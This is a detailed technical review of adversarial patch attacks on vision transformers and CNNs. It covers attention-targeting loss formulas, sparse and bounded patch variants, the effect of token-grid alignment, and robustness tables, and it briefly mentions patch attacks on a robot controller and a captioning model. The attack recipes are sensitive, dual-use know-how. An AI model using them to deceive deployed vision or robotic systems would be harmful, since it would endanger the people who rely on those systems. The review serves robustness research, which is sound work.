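Lovisotto and colleagues object to defining the loss on attention weights, as Patch-Fool does, because the softmax flattens the gradient there too. If the patch has weight w for some query, raising its score z changes the weight at the rate

dw/dz = w(1 − w)

The patch's attention weight changes with its score at a rate of 0.25 when the patch has half of the attention, but 0.005 when it has an equal share among 197 tokens. If another token's score exceeds all the rest by 12, the patch's weight and the rate are both about 0.000006. An attack on the weights therefore gets almost no gradient from the heads where the patch has the least attention. A loss on the score itself avoids this problem because its rate is always 1.

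For one head h in layer l, the Attention-Fool loss is the average score that the queries give the patched token k:

L(h, l) = (1/n) Σ B(j, k), with B = QKᵀ / √dₖ

where j runs over the n queries. Raising this loss moves the key of the patched token towards the queries as a group.

It isn't clear beforehand which head is easiest to mislead, so Lovisotto and colleagues combine all of them with a smooth version of the maximum. They apply it first over the heads of each layer and then over the layers, which amounts to

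L = log Σ exp(L(h, l))

with the sum over every head in the network. A plain average could favour small changes in many heads over a large change in a few. With the smooth maximum, the heads that the patch already attracts most strongly get more weight in the gradient.

The scale of queries and keys varies between heads, so Lovisotto and colleagues first rescale them to an average length of 1 within each head. Without this step, and with momentum in the optimiser, adding the attention term almost ruined the attack, leaving ViT-Base with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under cross-entropy alone. A badly scaled attention term had a similar effect on Patch-Fool.

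After rescaling, most scores are small, especially once divided by √dₖ, which is 8 in a Base model. The smooth maximum should then behave much like an average, unless the patch's key becomes far longer than the others. The ablation results fit this. A plain average over heads and layers left ViT-Base with 0.1% accuracy and DeiT-Base with 17.5%, almost the same as the 0.1% and 19.3% under the smooth maximum. Taking the single largest head made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracies of 45.5% and 58.5%.

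A second version of the loss uses only one query, that of the class token:

L*(h, l) = B(c, k)

where c is the class token. ViT and DeiT make their predictions from this token, so the attacker may gain more by misdirecting it than by misdirecting the average query. Lovisotto and colleagues add either version to the cross-entropy loss.

### When one key can attract every query

A score-based loss helps only if a small change to one token can give its key the highest attention score for nearly all queries. To find out when this is possible, Lovisotto and colleagues built an artificial attention head. Each token is a vector of dₖ random numbers with mean μ and variance 1. Its query is the vector times −w, and its key is the vector times w. The attacker can change each number in the first token by at most ε, and succeeds if that token's attention weight is at least 0.99 for at least 95% of the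 queries.

The ε needed for success falls as any of three quantities grows: the weight scale w, the dimension dₖ, or the distance of μ from zero. A short calculation shows why. Take a positive μ and let the attacker lower every number in the first token by ε. The score that token j gives the first token then rises by

w² ε (sum of token j's numbers) / √dₖ ≈ w² ε μ √dₖ

The result depends on all three quantities. With w = 1, μ = 1 and ε = 1, the score rises by about 8 when dₖ = 64 and by about 16 when dₖ = 256.

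The mean μ also affects how many queries one key can attract. If μ is zero, about half of the tokens have entries that sum to less than zero, so a change to a key that attracts half of the queries repels the other half. If μ is far from zero, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so moving one key towards the query cluster brings it closer to nearly all the queries.

Lovisotto and colleagues argue that trained vision transformers usually meet all three conditions. The key dimension is large by design, and the normalisation layers add a learned offset that moves the inputs to attention away from zero. To check the weight scale, the researchers multiplied the query matrix by the transposed key matrix and computed the largest singular value of the product, which is the most the product can stretch any vector.

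| Layer | Before training | ViT-Base, trained | DeiT-Base, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 |

Training raised the largest singular value in every layer, by a factor of 76 in the first layer of ViT-Base and 219 in the first layer of DeiT-Base. A large value makes a big shift in scores possible, but it describes only the direction of greatest stretch, and the attacker may not be able to push a token's vector that way. It is also a poor guide to which transformer is weaker, since DeiT-Base resisted the untargeted attacks better than ViT-Base even though its values are three to eight times as large.

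### Results on ImageNet

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16×16 patch in the top-left corner. The table gives robust accuracy, and its last two columns are for the attack with momentum plus an attention term.

| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, momentum | Plus all queries | Plus class token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – | – |
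| ViT-tiny | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-Base | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-Base, 384×384 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-tiny | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-Base | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 19.3% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-Base, 384×384 | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 40.6% |

The full attack fooled the Base ViT on all but one image in 1,000. It cut the 384×384 ViT's accuracy to 1.9% with a patch covering only 0.17% of the image. The class-token version was usually at least as strong as the version with all queries, and on DeiT-Base the all-queries version was weaker than an attack using cross-entropy alone.

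Momentum alone explains much of the drop in accuracy. It lowered DeiT-Base's accuracy from 36.0% to 16.8%, and adding the class-token term lowered it by only another 3.7 points, or 37 images. For ViT-Base without momentum, the class-token term lowered accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%, about as much as momentum did without the term. Both changes seem to help the optimiser get past flat parts of the loss, so a better general-purpose optimiser can partly replace an attention term. For the 384×384 DeiT, the last three columns differ by at most 19 images, so they don't show a real gain.

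Lovisotto and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool's attention loss with their own optimiser and patch position. ViT-Base kept 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-Base 52.9%, far more than under cross-entropy with momentum. They take this to confirm that attention weights make a poor target. However, they don't say whether they kept the step that removes conflicts between gradients, and in the ablation by Fu and colleagues, the same loss without that step was also much worse than cross-entropy. The weak result may therefore be due more to how the loss terms were combined than to targeting attention weights instead of scores.

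The attack's success also depends on which layer the attacker targets. When Lovisotto and colleagues applied the loss to the first layer alone, ViT-Base's accuracy fell to 0%, but targeting only the second layer left it at 39.1%. The most effective single layer to target in DeiT-Base was the eighth, which reduced accuracy to 18.4%. They found no pattern that would let an attacker choose a layer beforehand. They also plotted queries and keys from DeiT-Base and found that some patches caused an error while hardly changing attention in the last layer, so a map of that layer's attention can miss a successful attack.

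In targeted attacks, the attention term did not consistently help. With momentum, the patch produced the chosen class on 75.2% of images for DeiT-Base, and 77.1% with the class-token term. The figures were 42.7% and 43.6% for ViT-Base, and 38.9% for ResNet-50, which was attacked without an attention term. ViT-Base was much harder to push to a particular class than DeiT-Base, although it was easier to fool in the untargeted test. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that the two loss terms may need a different balance in targeted attacks. They used only one target class, and the choice of class may also have affected the results.

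### Was the comparison with ResNet-50 fair?

Lovisotto and colleagues write that all their transformers were considerably less robust than ResNet-50 when the patch was in the corner. But a CNN is much easier to fool with a patch in the centre. Under the strongest attack on each model, moving the patch to the centre cut ResNet-50's lead over DeiT-Base from 36 percentage points to 19. The 384×384 DeiT kept at least 42.3% accuracy under every attack with a central patch, more than ResNet-50 did, though its patch covered only a third as much of the image.

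The CNN was also attacked only with the generic cross-entropy loss, while the transformers were attacked with losses designed for their architecture. Fu and colleagues didn't use a special loss for the ResNets either. A comparable loss for a CNN might raise the activations near the patch in its intermediate feature maps, so that they dominate the final average. Neither paper tests this, so ResNet-50's figures could overstate its robustness, just as cross-entropy attacks made the transformers look more robust than they were.

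ResNet-50 was more robust than DeiT-Base even without the attention term. It led by about 10 points when both faced a central patch optimized using cross-entropy with momentum, and adding the attention term widened the lead to 19.

Model size and training are harder to rule out. The table has Tiny and Base transformers but none close to ResNet-50 in size. Its ResNet-50 has 80.6% clean accuracy, compared with 76.15% for the official version that Fu and colleagues attacked, so the two groups tested differently trained networks.

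### Attention-directed attacks on larger models

Later work has applied these ideas to models that combine images with text or produce actions. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks π₀, a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Its appendix measures how much attention the patch captures from the word naming the object the robot should grasp ("bowl"), using softmax weights averaged over layers and heads. A 32×32 patch covered 3.5% of the tokens of one camera image. That region received 1.7% of the word's attention to the image when the image was clean, and 28% to 33% during the first three steps of a failed attempt with the patch in place.

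These figures show that a patch can capture a large share of attention in a modern multimodal model. An average of about 30% could mean a moderate shift everywhere or nearly complete capture in some heads. The measurement also covers only one failed attempt and doesn't establish that the lost attention caused the failure.

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) adapted Patch-Fool to BLIP, a transformer that writes image captions. The attack is universal and targeted, and aims to make the caption contain a chosen word. Parekh optimised it on 20 photographs with the ordinary captioning loss, using attention only to find the tokens that ranked highest most often across the batch. The attack used seven of the model's 577 tokens, about 1.2% of the image, and succeeded on 94% to 96% of images.

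This result is striking because universal patches usually need far more area, but the evidence for it is thin. Each test set had only 50 images, and success varied with the word when the attacker had fewer tokens. With three tokens, the attack produced "bottle" on 80% of images and "dough" on 24%. Parekh attacked only one transformer, so the result doesn't show whether a CNN-based captioner would have resisted the attack better.

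*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* targets the attention of DINOv2 with faint changes across the whole image (at most 8/255 per pixel). Attacking the attention did more damage than attacking the model's output vectors for estimating depth and labelling image regions, but less for some other tasks.

### Tokens that collect attention without an attack

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes tokens in vision transformers that receive unusually high attention across many different ordinary images. These tokens lie mostly near the image borders and in the background.

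*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traced how tokens with unusually large vectors arise in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Across 1,000 images, these tokens appeared after the MLP in layer 6, and the class token then attended strongly to them. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active at these tokens. To test whether such neurons cause the effect, Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen token and set that neuron to zero at all other tokens. The large vector and the attention both moved to the chosen token.

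An adversarial patch could exploit this mechanism if its pixels activated the same neurons. Jiang and colleagues edited the neurons directly, so they don't show that pixels can do this. If tokens near the border were especially easy to turn into attention collectors, a corner patch should do more damage to a transformer than a central one. The class-token attack left ViT-Base with 0.1% accuracy when the patch was in the corner and 0.2% when it was in the centre. This gives no sign of such an effect, but both accuracies are too close to zero to rule one out.

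Jiang and colleagues also showed that attracting attention doesn't by itself make a token harmful. CLIP can misclassify a photograph because of words written on the object, and it did so on 50.5% of about 1,000 such images. When they moved the attention-collecting activations onto the tokens that contained the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, almost the same as when the writing was painted over with its average colour (7.6%). The affected tokens drew more attention but lost their local content, so the written words no longer affected the prediction. A successful patch must therefore attract attention while keeping content that leads to an error, which may be why Patch-Fool's attention term weakened the attack when Fu's group simply added it.

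### Changing how attention works

If the weakness lies in how the softmax divides attention, a different formula might reduce it. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested one that its designers intended to curb misplaced attention. Differential attention computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and subtracts one from the other:

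output = (A₁ − λA₂)V

with λ usually starting at 0.8. The subtraction cancels attention that both sets give to irrelevant tokens. But if a change in the image pushes A₁ up where it pushes A₂ down, the subtraction adds the two effects together. When both sets are equally sensitive and λ is 0.8, the combined weights can be 1.8 times as sensitive as A₁ alone if the effects are exactly opposed, and 0.2 times as sensitive if they match.

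When patches were placed at random, small one-layer transformers with differential attention were easier to fool than standard ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images. CLIP with differential attention was also easier to fool than standard CLIP on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, but the two versions differed only slightly under patch attacks on ImageNet. The theory concerns very small changes to the input, so it applies more naturally to faint changes across the whole image than to a patch whose pixels can take any value.

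*PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on image anomaly detection, argues that attention spread over many tokens is harder to attack than attention focused on a few. It sorted brain scans into five groups by how widely a Base ViT spread its attention in the last layer, and the groups with wider attention were less vulnerable. This agrees with the idea behind Gu and colleagues' Smoothed Attention. However, it compared images within one model, and images with concentrated attention may be easier to attack for other reasons.

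## How patch size and strength change the ranking

The ranking under Patch-Fool depends on the attacker's freedom to rewrite a whole token. Ordinary attacks that change the entire image very slightly give the opposite ranking. When Fu and colleagues let every pixel value move by up to 0.001 of its range, about a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-small kept 53.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 35.0%. To find where the ranking reverses between a faint change and full control of a token, they weakened Patch-Fool in two ways, by limiting the number of pixels it could change and by limiting the size of each change.

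### Limiting the number of pixels

Sparse Patch-Fool limits the attack to k pixels, which it selects during optimisation. Every pixel in the attacked tokens has a score. At each step the attack changes only the k pixels with the highest scores, then uses the gradient to update all the scores, including those of the unchanged pixels. The changed pixels can take any value.

The budgets are shares of the whole image. For a 224×224 image, 0.05% is about 25 pixels and 0.5% is about 251, almost all of the 256 pixels in a token. The table gives robust accuracy when all the changed pixels lie in one token.

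| Share of image | Changed pixels | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Base | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 25 | 68.99% | 57.01% | 72.96% | 58.57% |
| 0.10% | 50 | 59.74% | 48.96% | 65.26% | 48.12% |
| 0.30% | 151 | 26.84% | 30.69% | 41.23% | 29.89% |
| 0.40% | 201 | 16.63% | 26.52% | 32.13% | 25.12% |

DeiT-small led ResNet-50 in robust accuracy by 12 points when the attacker controlled 25 pixels of a token, but trailed by 10 points at 201 pixels. At 251 pixels, its robust accuracy was 7.89%, against 24.00% for ResNet-50. The ranking reversed when the attacker controlled between a fifth and three-fifths of the token. DeiT-Base still led ResNet-152 with 78% of the token under attack, and the two were about level with all of it under attack, so the reversal is clear only for the smaller pair.

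Fu and colleagues describe small budgets as close to the local perturbations that transformers already resist. A more specific possible explanation is that the softmax is sensitive to differences in score. An attacker with fewer pixels, or smaller changes, can raise the patched token's score by less. If that token starts with the same score as the 196 others, a rise large enough to give it 67% of the attention would give it only 9% if halved. A transformer's accuracy could then fall little until the attacker controlled most of the token's pixels, and fall sharply soon afterwards. Fu and colleagues don't report attention weights at each budget, so this explanation is untested.

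### Spreading the same pixels over many tokens

The same number of pixels can also be divided among several tokens, which leaves fewer changed pixels in each. This mostly hurt the CNN.

| Tokens sharing the pixels | 25 pixels: DeiT-small | 25 pixels: ResNet-50 | 251 pixels: DeiT-small | 251 pixels: ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.99% | 57.01% | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 4 | 65.99% | 47.96% | 3.61% | 6.93% |
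| 8 | 65.10% | 43.39% | 1.72% | 3.21% |
| 16 | 67.79% | 39.78% | 1.44% | 1.24% |
| 32 | 65.71% | 38.54% | 2.08% | 0.40% |
| all 196 | 68.39% | 49.20% | 3.57% | 0.16% |

With 25 pixels, DeiT-small's accuracy was about the same however the attacker spread them across tokens. With 251 pixels, DeiT-small was less robust than the other network when the pixels lay in eight or fewer tokens. It was more robust when they lay in 32 or more, but in that case both networks had almost completely failed.

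Fu and colleagues conclude that the number of changed pixels per token largely decides the ranking, but in their results the total number of changed pixels also matters. When one token was attacked, DeiT-small fell behind the convolutional network only after the attacker controlled more than 20% of the token. With four tokens, DeiT-small was ahead when about 15% of each token was changed (15.62% accuracy against 12.58%) and behind at about 20% (7.57% against 9.46%). With eight, it was already behind at 12%.

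Sparse Patch-Fool did not always find the best pixels. ResNet-50's accuracy under 25 changed pixels rose from 38.54% to 49.20% when the attacker could use all 196 tokens instead of 32, even though the wider choice includes every option in the narrower one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces a search that uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap and keeps a swap only if the loss improves. With 50 scattered pixels, this search cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 3.3%, whereas Sparse Patch-Fool left it at 24.16%. The two tests used different images and perhaps different weights, but the large gap suggests that Sparse Patch-Fool missed much stronger attacks. DeiT's accuracy figures may be too high for the same reason.

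Results from the newer attack also support the claim that transformers are less vulnerable than convolutional networks to changes in scattered pixels, at least after adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images for four models trained against faint changes to the whole image.

| Changed pixels | XCiT-S12 (transformer) | ResNet-50, Salman version | ResNet-50, Wong version | ResNet-18 |
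|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44.6% | 20.3% | 16.9% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 26.4% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 14.5% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

Unlike most transformers, XCiT uses attention that weighs feature channels against each other instead of tokens. It was also trained with a different recipe from the ResNets. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary self-attention provides the protection.

Joshi and colleagues got a different result in 2021. With 256 scattered pixels attacked, their ResNet-50 kept 13.95% accuracy and DeiT 4.65%, although a distilled DeiT kept 14.95%. Their attack chose its pixels once, from the gradient on the clean image, which is a poor way to pick pixels for a CNN. In the 2026 comparison, an older attack that also fixed its order of pixels from the clean gradient left the standard ResNet-50 with 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 50 pixels. The 2021 result therefore probably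 overstates the CNNs' robustness.

### Patches smaller than a token

An attacker who can change only a compact area smaller than a token faces a similar limit. Joshi and colleagues gave the attacker five square patches and varied their size. The table shows accuracy on their 300 images.

| Model | Kind | 1×1 | 4×4 | 8×8 | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | transformer | 71.1% | 55.2% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
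| DeiT | transformer | 78.4% | 68.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 62.1% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 0.3% |
| Wide ResNet | CNN | 44.9% | 28.2% | 9.6% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 75.1% | 64.8% | 38.9% | 8.6% |

With 4×4 patches, each covering 6% of a token, DeiT kept 28 points more accuracy than ResNet-50 and about as much as ResNet-101. With 8×8 patches, each covering a quarter of a token, the difference between DeiT and ResNet-50 was too small to distinguish them on 300 images, and ResNet-101 was much more accurate than both. Joshi and colleagues infer that transformers can compensate for adversarial changes within a token. That holds for the smallest patches but not for 8×8 patches, which left DeiT 60 points less accurate than 4×4 patches did.

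DeiT loses its lead over ResNet-50 when the attacker changes somewhere between 6% and 25% of each token, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' 15% to 20% for four tokens. The agreement is rough because the attacker chose the five most sensitive squares, and several of the small ones could have fallen in the same token.

### Limiting the size of each change

Mild Patch-Fool lets the attacker change every pixel in a token but clips each change to at most ε. The table gives accuracy with one token attacked.

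| Largest change, ε | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 57.57% | 45.31% | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 16/255 | 51.88% | 39.66% | 60.62% | 43.71% |
| 32/255 | 41.39% | 28.89% | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| 64/255 | 29.61% | 19.79% | 30.77% | 29.17% |
| 128/255 | 9.86% | 13.10% | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| no limit | 4.01% | 12.66% | 6.25% | 24.00% |

Both DeiTs were more robust than ResNet-50 at perturbation limits up to 64/255 and less robust at 128/255. ResNet-50 lost only five points between 64/255 and no limit, while DeiT-small lost 25. A one-token patch seems to do most of its damage to the CNN at moderate strength, but the transformer keeps getting worse as the limit rises.

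The same pattern appeared when Fu and colleagues limited the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At a limit of 0.5, DeiT-small was more accurate than ResNet-50, with 67.23% against 49.84%. At 4 they were almost level, and at 6 DeiT-small was less accurate, with 9.74% against 24.09%.

Attacking more tokens makes the ranking reverse at smaller pixel changes. With four tokens, DeiT-small led 28.33% to 15.02% at 8/255 but trailed 0.64% to 2.44% at 32/255.

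### The conflict at 8/255

Gu and colleagues also tested changes of at most 8/255 and got the opposite ranking. One attacked token fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on about 3% (2.9% in the paper's main text, 3.1% in its appendix). The rates were closer for their larger networks, at 4.1% for DeiT-small and 2.9% for ResNet-50. The two studies differ in at least four respects.

| | Gu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
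|---|---|---|
| Measure | fooling rate on images both networks classify correctly | accuracy on 2,500 random images |
| Training | DeiT's recipe for both networks | official weights for each |
| Attacked token | set beforehand | chosen by attention for DeiT, by saliency for ResNet |
| Attack | 10,000 gradient steps on cross-entropy | 250 steps, with an attention term for DeiT |
| DeiT-tiny | fooled on 11.2% | 57.57% accurate |
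| ResNet-18 | fooled on 3.1% | 45.31% accurate |

The choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict. Assuming the attack corrected no wrong answers, Fu and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny on 20% of the images it had classified correctly and ResNet-18 on 37%, so the transformer still did better. Gu and colleagues left out images that only one network got right, and many of these are probably borderline cases that a slight change could make a network misclassify. Leaving them out would lower the fooling rates for both networks but wouldn't obviously reverse the order.

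The rate for DeiT-tiny is about twice as high in Fu and colleagues' test as in Gu and colleagues', but the rate for ResNet-18 is about twelve times as high, so most of the conflict between the tests comes from the CNN.

The choice of token is one likely cause, because a CNN's vulnerability depends on where the patch is. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured this for ResNet-50 by pasting ready-made patches at thousands of positions on each image. A 50×50 patch placed at random fooled the network on 39% of images, but on 84% of images at least one position worked. For a 25×25 patch the figures were 19% and 79%. The higher figures overstate an attacker's likely success, because no saliency map would find the best position every time. But the smaller patch gained more from good placement, and the same may be true of a fainter one.

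Patch position can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. When Fu and colleagues chose the token at random and didn't limit how much it could change, they still fooled ResNet-18 on about 72% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 39% in Gu and colleagues' test. The other likely cause is how the ResNets were trained. Both studies used DeiT-tiny trained with its usual recipe, but Gu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 with that recipe, which includes heavy augmentation. Bai and colleagues had found that such augmentation makes a ResNet much more robust to patches made of textures.

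The attack could also have favoured DeiT in Fu and colleagues' test. Their usual starting step of 0.2 is several times the 8/255 limit (about 0.03). If they kept it for the bounded attack, many pixel values would have jumped between the two extremes instead of settling on the best value. But their attack did more damage to DeiT-tiny than Gu and colleagues' attack did, so there is no sign that it was especially weak against transformers.

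Joshi and colleagues' bounded test gives a third ranking. With one token attacked, DeiT kept 72.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 67.4%, a difference too small to be reliable with 300 images. With five tokens attacked, DeiT kept 6.3% and ResNet-50 kept 31.2%. The bound is uncertain because the paper gives it as eight grey levels in one place and one grey level elsewhere.

Neither Fu's group nor Gu's attacked both versions of ResNet-18 at the same positions with the same bounded attack, a test that would settle the matter. Until someone runs that test, training and position are the best explanations. The claim that transformers are weaker against faint changes to one token depends on how the CNN was trained.

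### Large patches

Once the attacker controls a large enough area of the image, vision transformers and convolutional networks both fail, so the comparison stops mattering. Gu and colleagues enlarged the patch while keeping every pixel change within 8/255.

| Patch size | Share of image | DeiT-small fooled | ResNet-50 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 0.5% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 32×32 | 2% | 38.7% | 20.9% |
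| 112×112 | 25% | 100% | 98.3% |
| 224×224 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When there is no limit on how much pixels can change, altering a much smaller area is enough to fool the models. In Joshi and colleagues' test, attacking ten whole tokens, about 5% of the image, reduced accuracy to zero for every transformer and to 1.7% for ResNet-101. Attacking forty tokens reduced it to zero for all the models. *Seeing Isn't Believing (2025)* also found that size matters on German traffic signs, where enlarging patches from 32×32 to 64×64 pixels made attacks more successful, particularly against larger models such as ViT-L/14.

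These results concern patches made for the model under attack, not universal patches borrowed from other models.

The table lists the budgets from faint to strong, with accuracy for DeiT-small and ResNet-50 unless it says otherwise.

| Attacker's budget | Transformer | CNN | Weaker family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, changes of at most 0.001 | 53.7% | 35.0% | CNN |
| 25 pixels in one token, any value | 69.0% | 57.0% | CNN |
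| 25 pixels spread over 32 tokens, any value | 65.7% | 38.5% | CNN |
| Five 4×4 patches, any value (DeiT, ResNet-50) | 68.8% | 40.5% | CNN, though ResNet-101 matches DeiT |
| One token, changes of at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% | disputed: CNN for Fu and colleagues, transformer for Gu and colleagues |
| One token, changes of at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% | transformer |
| One whole token, any value | 6.3% | 24.0% | transformer; DeiT-Base and ResNet-152 about level |
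| Two whole tokens, any value | 0.2% | 6.7% | transformer |
| Ten whole tokens, any value (DeiT, ResNet-101) | 0.0% | 1.7% | both fail |

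## Patches that do and do not line up with the token grid

Most of the attacks on transformers described so far used patches that fill whole tokens. An attacker who writes pixels directly into the model's input can always do this, but one who sticks a printed patch on an object cannot ensure it, because the camera's position determines where the patch falls on the grid. If the transformer's weakness depends on exact alignment, it matters much less in the physical world.

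### What misalignment changes

A token's vector is a weighted sum of its 768 pixel values. An aligned patch sets all of them, so the scene contributes nothing to that token. When the patch is misaligned, the vector is

Σ eᵢpᵢ (over the patch's pixels) + Σ eᵢxᵢ (over the scene's pixels)

where eᵢ is the set of weights for pixel i, and pᵢ and xᵢ are pixel values from the patch and the scene. The attacker controls only the first sum, and the second changes from one photograph to the next. In exchange, the patch influences more than one token.

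Suppose a 16×16 patch starts a pixels to the right of a grid line and b pixels below one, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 15 and all 256 offsets are equally likely. The patch is aligned with the grid at one offset, overlaps two tokens at 30, and overlaps four at the other 225. Its overlap with the token it covers most is as wide as the larger of a and 16 − a, which averages 12 pixels, and the average height is the same. The patch therefore fills an average of 12 × 12 = 144 of that token's 256 pixels, or 56%. At the worst offset, it fills a quarter of each of four tokens.

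When Fu and colleagues limited the number of pixels changed in a token, DeiT-small became weaker than ResNet-50 once the limit reached a level between a fifth and three-fifths of the token. An average of 56% is near the top of that range, so misalignment alone probably won't remove the transformer's disadvantage.

The offset matters less for larger patches. Up to 15 pixels can fall before the first grid line, and a whole token needs 16 more, so a square patch 31 pixels wide always contains at least one whole token. In general, a square patch of width s ≥ 16 pixels contains at least ⌊(s − 15)/16⌋² whole tokens wherever it lands, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

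| Patch width | Share of a 224×224 image | Whole tokens, aligned | Whole tokens, worst offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 31 | 1.9% | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 2.0% | 4 | 1 |
| 48 | 4.6% | 9 | 4 |
| 64 | 8.2% | 16 | 9 |
| 80 | 12.8% | 25 | 16 |

### Moving a finished patch

Gu and colleagues optimised patches at aligned positions and then moved them within the same image without changing their pixels. The table gives the fooling rates, and those for the original position come from their main test.

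| Shift | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 1 pixel | 0.06% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels | 0.31% | 8.43% | 0.46% | 29.15% |
| 32 pixels | 0.48% | 4.26% | 0.56% | 18.19% |
| 16 pixels in both directions | 0.35% | 4.97% | 0.49% | 21.23% |

Gu and colleagues describe a patch that is shifted exactly onto another token as still "highly effective". That is fair for DeiT-tiny, where the patch kept almost half of its original fooling rate after a 16-pixel shift, but generous for DeiT-small, where the rate fell from 61.5% to 8.43%. Shifted patches still did more damage than finished patches pasted into other images, which fooled DeiT-small 2.1% of the time and DeiT-tiny 6.4%. After a shift, the patch has a different position vector and hides different content, and either change could spoil a pattern tuned to one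 place.

A one-pixel shift was far worse for the attacker. After the shift, the model multiplies each pixel value by the weights intended for its neighbour. Adversarial patterns usually look like noise, with sharp differences between adjacent pixels, so the resulting vector can be very different. Loss of area can't explain the weaker attack, since the shifted patch still covers 15 of the original token's 16 columns.

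A second test, with patches 112 pixels wide, supports this explanation. After a four-pixel shift along one axis, such a patch still covers 42 whole tokens, but its pattern no longer lines up with the token grid. The patches fooled DeiT-small 5.25% of the time after this shift, compared with 34.5% after a 16-pixel shift, which keeps the pattern aligned. On DeiT-tiny, the rates were 12.75% and 54%. The patches fooled ResNet-50 about 6% of the time after either shift.

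The ResNets stayed below 1% at every shift of the token-sized patch, so finished patches are fragile on CNNs too, as Karmon and colleagues had found on Inception v3. CNNs also have grids, finer than the token grid, because they skip positions when they shrink their feature maps. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026), which studies errors that the token grid causes on ordinary images, notes that this shrinking makes CNNs sensitive to small shifts. The patch still failed on ResNet-50 after a shift of 32 pixels, which keeps it aligned with all of the network's grids. This suggests that the patch depended on the pixels around it.

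### Optimising the patch off the grid

An attacker who knows where a patch will be can optimise it for that position, so moving a finished patch doesn't show how well a transformer resists misaligned ones. When Gu and colleagues optimised token-sized patches for random positions, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell to 47.9%, from 61.5% for aligned patches. They report that the transformer was still more vulnerable than the ResNet, which has no token grid and was fooled on 30.6% of images in the main test. If the ResNet's rate is about the same at random positions, misalignment cut the gap from 31 percentage points to about 17, and alignment would account for a little less than half of DeiT-small's disadvantage.

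In the most direct comparison, *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) tested 16×16 patches in two kinds of position. Patches on the token grid have 196 possible positions, while patches centred on a crossing of grid lines have 169 and cover a quarter of each of four tokens. The attack maximised the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. For each image, they ran 20 steps at every position, kept the most promising fifth of the positions of each type, and ran 480 more steps on those. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images. The last three columns are for models trained against faint changes to the whole image, and XCiT is the transformer whose attention compares feature channels.

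| Patch | DeiT-S | XCiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S, adv. trained | XCiT-S, adv. trained | ResNet-50, adv. trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | under 2% | 24.7% | 20.4% | 15.3% |
| on a crossing | 0.0% | 4.9% | 1.8% | 22.5% | 20.1% | 17.4% |
| worse of the two, per image | 0.0% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 21.4% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

Misaligning the patch with the token grid did not protect the ordinary DeiT-small. Aligned patches raised its loss much more, but an image counts as fooled once a wrong class overtakes the true one, and raising the loss further adds no errors. The higher loss would help a weaker attack, or one confined to a single position, which is probably why alignment mattered in Gu and colleagues' experiments. They optimised each patch for one position, while Croce and Hein let the attacker search for the best position on each image.

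Croce and Hein go further and advise attackers to spread a patch over several tokens, but their evidence for this is slight. The off-grid patches did better than the aligned ones by 18 images in 1,000 on the ordinary XCiT and by 22 on the adversarially trained DeiT. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which has no token grid, the aligned patches did better by 21, so differences of this size can evidently arise without any effect of the grid.

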